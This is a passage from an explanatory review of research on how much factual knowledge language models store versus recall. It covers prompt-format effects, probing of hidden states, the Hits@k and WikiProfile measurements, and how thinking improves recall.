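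1. Both copies practised on the capitals of 1,000 countries. One copy saw only statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts as statements and in four more forms: a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and a command. Both read the same amount of text.
2. Both copies then trained on exactly the same text about the other 1,000 countries. This text contained only statements, and each fact appeared about eleven times.

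The researchers tested 300 of the facts from the second stage. The statement was the only test prompt that appeared in either copy's training data. The scores are averages over eight repetitions of the experiment.

| Prompt | Practice on statements only | Practice on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
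| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |

The first row shows that both copies had learned the new capitals almost perfectly. They also gave the right answers nearly the same probability after a statement. But with the list form in the second row, the first copy failed on every fact, while the second failed on almost none. Since the second stage was identical, the difference must come from practice before either copy was trained on these countries.

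More training on the new facts didn't help. The researchers extended the second stage from 1,200 updates to 4,800, and the first copy still scored 0.0% on the list form. A lower learning rate made no difference either.

The last few words of the prompt mattered most. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the first copy's score from 0.0% to 94.8%. Across 16 prompts, that copy averaged 2% when only the final word matched the training sentence and 97% when the last four tokens did. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text at the start had very little effect.

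Practice helped even when its facts were false or weren't about capitals. After practice that paired each country with another country's capital, the model scored 63.9% on the list form. After practice on currencies, it scored 90.0%. Neither kind of practice could have supplied the answers. A small amount of practice also helped. In a variation without the earlier practice on several forms, the researchers wrote 5% of the new facts in the five forms and tested the model on others it had seen only as statements. It scored 38.1% on the list form, compared with 0.3% when the same 5% were reworded as different statements, so variety helped only if it included other ways of asking.

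To find the cause, Jang, Kim and Lee looked at the context state, their name for the model's internal numbers at the last token of the prompt. When they gave the first copy the list form but replaced its context state with the one the same copy produced for "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. Putting the list form's state into the statement lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. A random state of the same size recovered no accuracy.

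Accuracy was 95.1% when the replacement state came from a prompt about a different country and 94.6% when it came from a question about currencies, so the state didn't supply the answer. Most of the effect came from a single direction in the model's internal numbers, the average difference between prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon. The researchers calculated this direction from prompts that don't mention capitals, such as "The value of X is", and adding it to the list form's state raised accuracy to 92.1%.

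These swaps did not change the weights, so they show that the first copy had already stored the capitals. Its 0.0% on the list form was a complete failure to recall them, and a researcher who tried only that form would have concluded that the model had learned nothing.

The context state also affects how a model stores a fact. In another run, the researchers shifted the model's context state towards those of other forms while training it on the usual statements, then removed the shift before the test. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after training without a shift and 10.0% after training with a random one. Earlier practice probably works in a similar way. In the copy that had practised on five forms, a statement and a list prompt produced similar context states, so the model could also recall a fact learned from the statement when given the list prompt. This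 may partly explain why pre-instruction-tuning and mixing questions into training help, although those experiments used longer texts.

The failure was less severe in some other models. After practice on statements only, Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.8% on the list form, but Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3%, presumably because its pre-training had included more text in similar forms. All the models in the experiment had at most 1.5 billion weights, and the facts came in single sentences. A large model that has read millions of lists and questions is unlikely to fail just because a prompt is in list form. It could still fail on less familiar kinds of request, and natural documents also contain the misleading cues that earlier experiments found.

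### When is tuning a fair test of stored knowledge?

A tuned model's right answer is evidence about the base model only if the tuning didn't supply that answer. Researchers who write their own tuning data can check this, as Yang, Zang and colleagues did by removing overlapping facts. They can't check it for most commercial assistants, because the companies don't publish their tuning data. The tuning also has to come after the model has learned the facts. If it comes before, as with Jang, Kim and Lee's five forms, it changes how the model stores the facts, so the score is no longer a measure of the original model.

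The tuning should also do as little damage as possible. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest using questions that the base model can already answer at least some of the time, and stopping early. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the attention weights and freezing the rest also helps. Their model learned how to answer but picked up just 1% of the unknown facts in its tuning data, and it still answered 93.1% of the well-known questions outside that data. Such tuning can hardly add knowledge, so the model's right answers are easier to interpret.

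Even careful tuning can hide facts, so a tuned model's wrong answer is weak evidence that the base model did not store the fact. The best estimate counts every fact that either the tuned model or the base model, with examples in its prompt, gets right, just as it would count a fact that a model gets right under any wording of a question. It excludes facts in the tuning data and lucky guesses.

Counting a question as known if either the base or the instruction-tuned model answered it correctly would raise the base model's score on knowledge questions by up to 13.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and up to 5.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. At the larger size, a researcher who tested only the tuned model would miss the 23.4% of questions that only the base model answered correctly.

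## Do models hold answers internally that they do not give?

Even when a model writes a wrong answer, it assigns a probability to every other token it could have written. It computes these probabilities from internal numbers called hidden states, which never appear in its output. Researchers have searched both the probabilities and the hidden states for right answers that an ordinary test misses. Neither kind of search changes the model's weights, so any right answers it finds must come from the model, from lucky guesses or from the search method itself.

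### The next most likely tokens

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked at the probabilities. In one of their examples, a model gives the capital of Washington State as "Seattle" but also assigns a high probability to "Olympia", the right answer. To count such cases, they defined

Hits@k = (questions with a right answer among the k most likely tokens) / (all questions)

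Researchers tested Llama-3-8B on questions from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. The model's top-ranked token was correct for 17.2% of the questions (Hits@1), and the correct token was among its top five for 57.9% (Hits@5). The researchers conclude that the model stores far more knowledge than its answers show.

Part of the jump probably comes from the model declining to answer. The prompt told it to say "unsure" if it didn't know, and more than half of its responses on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. In those cases, a useless token ranked first and any real answer ranked lower.

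Guessing can also produce a jump like this. Suppose we ask a model for the birthplaces of 100 film directors, and it ignores their names and always ranks the same five cities highest.

| Rank | City | Directors born there | Hits@k down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York | 17 | 17% |
| 2 | London | 13 | 30% |
| 3 | Los Angeles | 11 | 41% |
| 4 | Paris | 9 | 50% |
| 5 | Mumbai | 8 | 58% |

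This model gets almost exactly the reported scores without any information about where particular directors were born. The matching rule also makes hits easier, because a token counts if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. For example, "New" would be a hit for a director born in Newcastle.

Tao and colleagues argue that Hits@k measures real knowledge because the gap appears in every subject area they tested, and because Hits@k ranks models differently from accuracy. But guessing would also produce both patterns. They don't report the score of a program that always guesses common answers, or how often a model's top five tokens include the answer to a different question of the same kind. Either figure would help show how much of the 57.9% could come from guessing.

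Their detailed results give more reason for doubt. These are the scores on the most popular tenth of DBpedia subjects:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with "unsure" removed | Hits@5 | Hits@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.2% | 2.4% | 23.3% | 75.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 16.7% | 32.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.8% | 13.6% | 48.3% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.2% | 23.0% | 57.8% | 92.1% |

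Qwen2-1.5B answered about one question in eighty correctly, yet its Hits@100 was higher than Mistral-7B's. It is unlikely to have stored more of these facts. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by almost half from the most to the least popular subjects, from 9.8% to 5.1%, while its Hits@100 fell only from 90.5% to 87.1%. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model remembers obscure subjects but can't express what it knows. Hits@100 would also hold steady if it came largely from guesses, since a guess doesn't depend on how famous the subject is.

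The 57.9% figure doesn't fit these results. Llama-3-8B's Hits@5 was 48.3% on popular subjects, 42.4% on less popular ones and 36.9% on rare ones, so no average of the three could reach 57.9%.

The third column of the table is better evidence because the model gets only one attempt and has to finish the answer. The researchers removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the most likely remaining token and let the model continue from it. Llama-3-8B gained 3.8 points and Llama-3-70B gained 11.8, which more than doubled the larger model's score. Some of the extra correct answers may be lucky guesses, but the instruction to admit uncertainty clearly suppressed some right answers. The gain is still much smaller than the gap between Hits@1 and Hits@5 suggests.

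### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared complete answers instead of single tokens. (Zorik Gekhman also led the 2024 study of tuning on unfamiliar facts.) They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above plausible wrong ones. For a question q and some method S of scoring answers,

K(q) = (1 / |Ω|) · Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

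Ω is the set of all pairs of one right answer a and one wrong answer ã. The bracket equals 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so K is the share of pairs in the right order. By this definition, a model has full knowledge of a fact when K is 1.

The definition works with any scoring method, so the same measure can be used to compare what a model expresses with what it contains. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. An internal score can also use hidden states. For this, they used a probe, a linear classifier that estimates whether a candidate answer is right from the model's hidden state after the question and answer. If the internal score ranks answers clearly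 better than every external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

In one question, Gemma-2-9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
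| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight, so the model gets a perfect K score, which counts as fully knowing the fact. But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right. K measures only the order of the answers, so a perfect score doesn't require a high probability for any of them.

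The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, because the answers to such questions are hard to guess. It tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 answers from each model and also collected its most likely answer. They added the reference answer to this set if it was missing. Another model marked the answers. A check by hand suggested that these marks were over 99% accurate, while exact match with the reference answer would have recognised only 19 to 40% of the right answers, depending on the kind of question.

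The researchers trained the probe on questions the model could answer, pairing each right answer with a wrong one the model had also produced. They also removed training facts that overlapped with the test, so that the probe couldn't learn the test answers itself.

The probe beat the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average its K was 40% higher:

relative gap = (K from the probe − best external K) / best external K

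If the best external score ordered half of the pairs correctly, a gap of 40% would mean that the probe ordered 70% of them correctly. It would not mean that the model knows 40% more facts. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

Asking the model to judge an answer was always the best external method. Even without a probe, the models could often recognise a right answer that they were unlikely to write. The gap between the probe and the external methods also depends on which external methods the researchers tried, and they say they did not optimise their prompts. A better way of asking could narrow the gap, and a better probe could widen it.

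### Right answers that never come up

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. The researchers then added the reference answer to the list, and for 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. This fell to 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required that the model give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

Rewording a question or sampling more answers helped in earlier tests, but these methods work only if the model sometimes writes the correct answer. For these questions, even 1,000 attempts would have suggested that the model didn't know the fact.

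I'm slightly cautious about the 9%, because the model produced all of the wrong answers, whereas the added correct answer came from a database. Adding plausible wrong answers from the same database, such as another person's spouse, would show whether the probe sometimes ranks an answer higher just because it comes from outside the model's sample.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose an answer from the samples.

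| How the answer was chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ordinary answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Probe's choice from 1,000 samples | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice, with the reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |
| At least one right answer in the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |

Choosing from the sampled answers gained only one to three points. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least, so a model can rank answers much better internally without getting many more questions right. The last row shows that Gemma produced a right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts for half of the questions. However, its hidden states usually didn't distinguish that answer from the wrong ones, and Gekhman and colleagues suspect that many of these answers were guesses, so it would be a mistake to count every such answer as something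 the model knows.

### How much is really hidden?

A probe that beats a model's written answers may be detecting information that is also in the output probabilities. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested this with logic problems. A model had to answer YES if a conclusion followed from the given premises and NO if it didn't. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were invalid.

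Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But its preference for YES was usually stronger when the conclusion was valid. The table uses AUC to compare how well this preference and a probe separate valid from invalid conclusions. AUC is the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
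|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the preference for YES over NO | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe added 0.076 for the smallest model and 0.008 for the largest. Most of the information had reached the output, but the smallest model favoured YES so strongly that it never answered NO. Moving the cut-off between the two answers, a single number fitted on other logical structures, raised its accuracy to 81.0%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mainly by correcting the same bias. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO.

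Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is a bias of this kind. That doesn't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a cut-off doesn't change. Gekhman and colleagues also compared their probe with the model's own probability of judging an answer correct, which is close to the YES-or-NO preference, and the probe still did better. The results probably differ because a logic problem contains everything the model needs, whereas a question about an obscure author depends on recall. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to output signals improved the AUC of error detection by only 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.005 on a second task.

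Hidden states might also predict right answers without revealing anything about a particular model's memory, for example by reflecting how easy a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of a different model reading the same question. For two of the three models tested, the other model's states worked about as well as the model's own on factual questions. But the models were right or wrong on the same questions about 80% of the time, so each was a good stand-in for the others. On questions where two models disagreed, a model's own states were about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

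A model's hidden states contain some information about its factual memory, although much of a probe's success can come from detecting how hard the question is. Gekhman and colleagues removed this shortcut by ranking several answers to the same question.

### Probes on statements that models write themselves

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct contrary evidence. Servedio and colleagues repeated a 2023 experiment in which Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's hidden states. Many of the false sentences were absurd, such as one about zebras flying. Servedio and colleagues reproduced the original results, then made the task harder in two steps.

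First, they replaced the false sentences with ones that the model found plausible. Then they dropped the sentence templates. They had each model answer quiz questions from TriviaQA ten times each, and kept the answers to questions it got right about half the time. They trained the probe on questions from some quiz websites and tested it on questions from another.

| Sentences to judge | Llama-2-7B | OPT-6.7B |
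|---|---|---|
| Original true and false sentences | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| More plausible false sentences | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| The model's own quiz answers | 59.4% | 58.3% |

(Accuracy is averaged over topics, for the layer of the model that worked best.)

The probe did fairly well on plausible falsehoods, but on the models' own answers it was less than ten points better than guessing. Adjusting the cut-off didn't help, and results were similar on two other question sets. A probe that scores over 80% on tidy sentences could therefore be almost useless for finding mistakes in what a model writes.

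This weakens the general claim that models know when they are wrong, but it doesn't refute *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues also used answers written by the models, so absurd falsehoods can't explain their result. Their probe only had to order answers to the same question, while Servedio and colleagues' probe had to judge sentences on different subjects by a common standard. The choice of questions also matters, because Servedio and colleagues assumed that a model which is right half of the time has some knowledge of the fact. The model may instead be switching between two guesses, with no knowledge for a probe to detect.

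Other work finds that truth probes are often specialised. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that their probes worked across tasks only when the tasks needed similar skills. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks mostly rely on nearly unrelated directions in the hidden states.

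Three papers partly answer this objection. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that poor transfer depends more on the model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that it also depends on the layer. A probe trained on simple facts classified negated sentences almost exactly backwards in early layers but handled them well in middle ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth, but not to lies told to please the user. Training on every type at once worked for all of them. None of these results shows that a probe trained on quiz answers would work on any topic, but they make it less likely that complete failure is the general rule.

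A more basic problem is that a probe may detect recall instead of truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's errors into two kinds. When a model says that an unknown person was born in Portland, the answer has little to do with the name. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a real association with Obama, but the wrong one. To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its predictions changed.

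Detection methods spotted the first kind of error well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on wrong associations. Wrong associations made up 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors, so a method can score well overall despite this weakness. They were more common for popular subjects. The mistake about the Volvo B58 also looks like a wrong association, and the probe succeeded there, but Gekhman and colleagues picked that example as an illustration.

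### What this means for small and untuned models

Jiang and colleagues suspected that small size and missing instruction-tuning had made earlier models look ignorant. The instruction-tuned models in *Inside-Out* had 7 to 9 billion weights, far more than the versions of BART and T5 in the studies that Jiang and colleagues cited. These models still ranked answers better internally than their outputs showed, so such a gap doesn't imply that a model is too small or lacks tuning. Gemma's gap was four times Llama's even though the two are close in size and both are tuned, so something else about their design or training must matter.

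The gap doesn't disappear in much larger models either. Removing "unsure" helped Llama-3-70B more than Llama-3-8B. Using a different kind of test, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* that frontier models encode nearly all the facts they were asked about but fail to recall many of them. Tests could still underestimate small models by more. The probe's advantage shrank with model size on the logic problems, as it had on TruthfulQA, but *Inside-Out* covers too narrow a range of sizes to show whether it also shrinks on plain facts.

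Gekhman and colleagues' method could also help show how much Llama-2 7B had stored from the film articles when it scored 30.3%. Researchers could keep that model's weights fixed, sample many answers to each question it missed, add the right one, and rank them all with a probe trained on other films. If "Jennifer Lame" regularly ranked above other editors' names, the model had linked her to *Oppenheimer* but could not give her name as the answer. If it didn't, the link might be missing, or the probe might not be good enough to find it.

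## How much do frontier models know that ordinary questions miss?

Probing requires a model's hidden states, which outside researchers can't see in most commercial models. Calderon and Yona used a method that needs only a model's answers. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the beginning of the article the fact came from, and whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the article. They tested 13 models, the newest of which were Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

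### Ten questions about each fact

Their test, WikiProfile, covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form Love and Money, a Scottish band. Each fact has ten questions:

- Two test whether the model has stored the fact. The model sees the article up to the word before "Bobby Paterson". In one version it continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the bassist's name.
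- Four test recall without the article. Two ask for the bassist, once in wording close to the article's and once in everyday wording. The other two reverse the question and ask for the band.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

The models answered each question eight times directly and eight times with thinking, which means generating intermediate text before the final answer. For the first two questions, only the direct answers counted, because thinking might let a model work out a fact it had never stored.

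Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers. GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160. Leaving out answers that were only partly right or impossible to judge, the grade for a question is

g = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

A model has encoded a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with the article. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four recall questions.

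| Model | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known | Neither encoded nor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% | 8.4% |

(The first three groups contain only encoded facts. In the few remaining cases, a model knew a fact with thinking although it had failed both questions with the article.)

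Gemini 3 Pro had encoded about 98% of the facts but knew only 72.2% without thinking. A test without thinking would therefore miss encoded facts that make up 25.8% of all those tested. For GPT-5 the figure is 33.7%. Calderon and Yona conclude that the best models now get facts wrong mainly because they can't recall them, and much less often because they never encoded them.

These percentages may not hold for later models. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, yet it encoded fewer facts and knew fewer of them. The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers very probably include in their training text, so models may have stored a much smaller share of the facts that appear only in obscure sources.

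### How the definitions widen the gap

Part of the 26 points comes from the definitions. To count as having encoded a fact, a model has to pass only one of two tests, but to count as knowing it, the model has to pass all four. Suppose a model passes each test with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others:

chance of counting as encoded = 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 0.99

chance of counting as known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

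This produces a gap of 33 points even though the tests are equally hard. The real effect must be smaller, because a model that passes one test on a fact is more likely to pass the others.

Calderon and Yona chose this asymmetry deliberately. They argue that a single successful reproduction is enough to show that a fact is in the weights, while real knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the question or whether they reverse it. This definition of knowledge is sensible but much stricter than an ordinary test, which usually asks about each fact once.

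The separate results for the two directions better show what an ordinary test would miss. Of the facts it had encoded, Gemini 3 Pro passed both forward questions (such as the two about the bassist) for 86.9%, both reversed questions for 81.2%, and all four for about 74%. A test with only forward questions would therefore miss about 13% of the encoded facts, half of the 26% for which the model failed at least one of the four questions.

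The 0.5 threshold matters less. When Calderon and Yona raised it to 0.99 for both definitions, the best models still encoded nearly all the facts. But changing the threshold doesn't change the rule of one in two against four in four.

### Could the article give the answer away?

The beginning of an article might help a model infer a fact it never stored. The passages have a median length of 100 words, and the one about Love and Money includes the band's city, the year it formed and three members. A model that knew about other Glasgow musicians might guess the bassist from those details.

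Calderon and Yona tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. The answer never appears in the passage, and their instructions ruled out easy completions, such as "South Africa" after a sentence placing an airline in Johannesburg. Of 33,709 candidate answers, 12,031 passed three further checks. They also checked the final set by hand and removed fewer than 2% of the facts.

Nearly all of this filtering relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgement of what is easy to guess, and a stronger model may be able to guess more. The passages can't often give the answer away by themselves, because Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion weights, passed the encoding test for only 14.3% of the facts. But a model that knows more about the subject could still infer the answer from them. Running the same test on events from after a model's training would show how often this happens, since the model couldn't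 have stored those facts.

If the encoding test overstates how many facts a model stores, the gap between storage and recall is smaller than it looks. This objection applies less to the facts that Gemini 3 Pro recalled only with thinking, because it answered those correctly without the article.

### Storage and recall in larger models

The table shows how the results change with size across the four Gemma 3 models. Its last column is r in the earlier formula, score = s × r, where s is the encoded share.

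| Gemma 3 | Encoded | Known without thinking | Encoded but not known, even with thinking | Share of encoded facts known without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 13.0% | 6% |
| 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 28.9% | 24% |
| 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 32.8% | 37% |
| 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 31.6% | 47% |

The share of facts that a model had neither encoded nor knew fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. The share it had encoded but didn't know rose from 13.0% to about 32%. Calderon and Yona conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better.

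The last column, however, suggests that recall improves with model size. The 1B model had few recall failures only because it had encoded so few facts. It knew 6% of the facts it had encoded, while the 27B model knew 47% of its own. Between 4B and 27B, s rose by a factor of 1.8 and r by a factor of almost 2, so better recall contributed at least as much to the higher scores as extra storage did. The strict definition of knowing probably exaggerates the rise in r, since a model has to pass all four questions and a moderate improvement on each therefore becomes a large one overall. Even so, the figures give no reason to think that recall fails to improve as models grow.

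### Rare facts and reversed questions

Low scores on obscure facts can come more from failures of recall than from gaps in what a model has encoded. Calderon and Yona compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. GPT-5 had encoded 98.4% of the popular facts and 90.7% of the rare ones, a difference of under 8 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 77.8% of the popular ones without thinking but only 52.9% of the rare ones, a difference of 25 points.

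The definitions probably exaggerate this contrast too. If a model passed each test independently with a probability of 0.95 for popular facts and 0.85 for rare ones, it would count as encoding 99.8% of the popular facts and 97.8% of the rare ones, but as knowing only 81% and 52%. The finding that GPT-5 had stored most of the rare facts doesn't depend on this comparison. The difference in storage was much larger in the Gemma 3 models, at 23 points for the 27B version, which fits the earlier evidence that small models lose rare material first.

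Reversed questions were also harder for almost every model, as earlier work on the reversal curse would predict. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered 83% of the forward questions and 74% of the reversed ones about facts it had encoded.

The difference disappeared in multiple choice, where GPT-5 passed 86.0% of the forward questions and 90.7% of the reversed ones. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions in this format. Calderon and Yona take this to mean that models have learned the connection in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

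A simpler explanation is that the options let a model recall the fact in the direction it learned it. Suppose the question is which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If Oasis is one of the four options, the model can go from "Oasis" to the club and see that it fits. In an open question, it has no band to start from. So the multiple-choice result shows that the fact is in the weights, but not that the model can recall the band from the club.

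### Why the wording hardly mattered

Calderon and Yona ran 104 comparisons between wording close to the article's and everyday wording, covering every model with and without thinking, and found no significant difference in any of them. This looks hard to reconcile with the result for the small Pythia model, which had learned new capitals but couldn't give them in list form.

The two experiments changed different things. Both WikiProfile versions are complete questions, such as "What is the name of the bassist who..." and "Who was the bassist that...", whereas Pythia failed when the whole form of the request changed. The closest equivalent in WikiProfile is the change from continuing an article to answering a question without the article, and the models then failed to give many facts they had given before.

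Commercial models also train on huge numbers of questions in every style, whereas the copy of Pythia that failed had practised only on statements. Even the small Qwen2.5-1.5B did much better than Pythia after the same narrow practice. The smallest Gemma 3 model also showed no significant effect of wording, but it knew so few facts that an effect would have been hard to detect.

The comparisons could also have missed some effects. They were based on how many facts a model got right under each wording, so a model could get different facts right under the two wordings and still have the same total. The statistical correction for running 104 tests is also strict, so differences of a few points might not have reached significance. So rephrasing ordinary questions probably won't change a frontier model's overall score much, but it may change the answer about a particular fact.

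### What thinking adds

Thinking recovered more of the missing facts than rewording did. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro missed 25.8 points of what it had encoded, and thinking recovered 14.9 of those points, or 58%. The models trained to use thinking recovered between 40% and 65% of what they had missed. Thinking helped with fewer than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. It helped most where recall was weakest. It added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones in Gemini 3 Pro, and it cut the gap between forward and reversed questions from 9 points to 2 in GPT-5.

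More varied guessing can't explain this. It would raise the chance that at least one of the eight answers was right, but the models trained to use thinking also got more questions right nearly every time. The larger Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, got more questions right at least once but fewer right nearly every time. The benefit may therefore depend on training, although these models also differ in other ways.

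It is not obvious why thinking should help a model answer a question like who played bass in a band, since there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*, using models that can answer with thinking on or off. They put 2,000 factual questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. Half the questions came from a corrected version of SimpleQA and half from EntityQuestions.

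Their main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a model gives the right answer with probability p each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The advantage of thinking lasted up to 100 attempts and often grew. On the SimpleQA questions, thinking almost doubled Qwen3-32B's score for some numbers of attempts. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, its advantage should shrink with more attempts, because the model without thinking would eventually find the same answers. Even an answer with a 1% chance on each attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100.

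Thinking didn't help more on the roughly 100 SimpleQA questions that needed several steps or some reasoning than on the rest. That group is small, but the result suggests that most of the gain came from better recall.

The researchers found two mechanisms, and the first doesn't depend on what the thinking contains. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer.

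| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy of a single answer | SimpleQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so extra tokens let it do more before it answers. To check whether the gain came only from switching thinking on, the researchers also tried a single "Let me think.", which did consistently worse than the long filler. On SimpleQA, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler but then declined.

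When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. The thinking only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't carry out. Gemini also answered 2018 with long filler, but it answered incorrectly with the short filler.

Filler provided most of the improvement for a single answer. It did much less well on a measure that gives more weight to large numbers of attempts, so the content of the thinking seems to matter more for answers that are very hard to reach.

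Gekhman and colleagues call the second mechanism factual priming. The model writes down related facts, which help it recall the answer. To test this, the researchers extracted the facts from Gemini's thinking, removed any that restated the question or gave its answer, and supplied the rest as a short list. With thinking switched off, the list helped far more than filler of the same length. When the list replaced the original thinking, the model did better still, and on EntityQuestions it did as well as with ordinary thinking.

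In one case, researchers asked Gemini to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers supplied the list without the statement about the tenth king. When they supplied filler instead, it named the seventh king. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), a short summary of the study, calls the earlier kings a "semantic warm-up".

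The list might also help because its nine names rule out nine wrong answers, or because continuing a list is close to what a model does in pre-training. The right name could also remain on a list in some other role, since the filter removed only statements that tied the answer to the question. The comparison with filler shows that the facts help, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

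Related facts that a model makes up can also mislead it. The researchers used a model with web search to check every fact in the thinking. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy to 31.3% on SimpleQA and 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Those scores are not purely closed-book, because choosing the attempts requires a web search.

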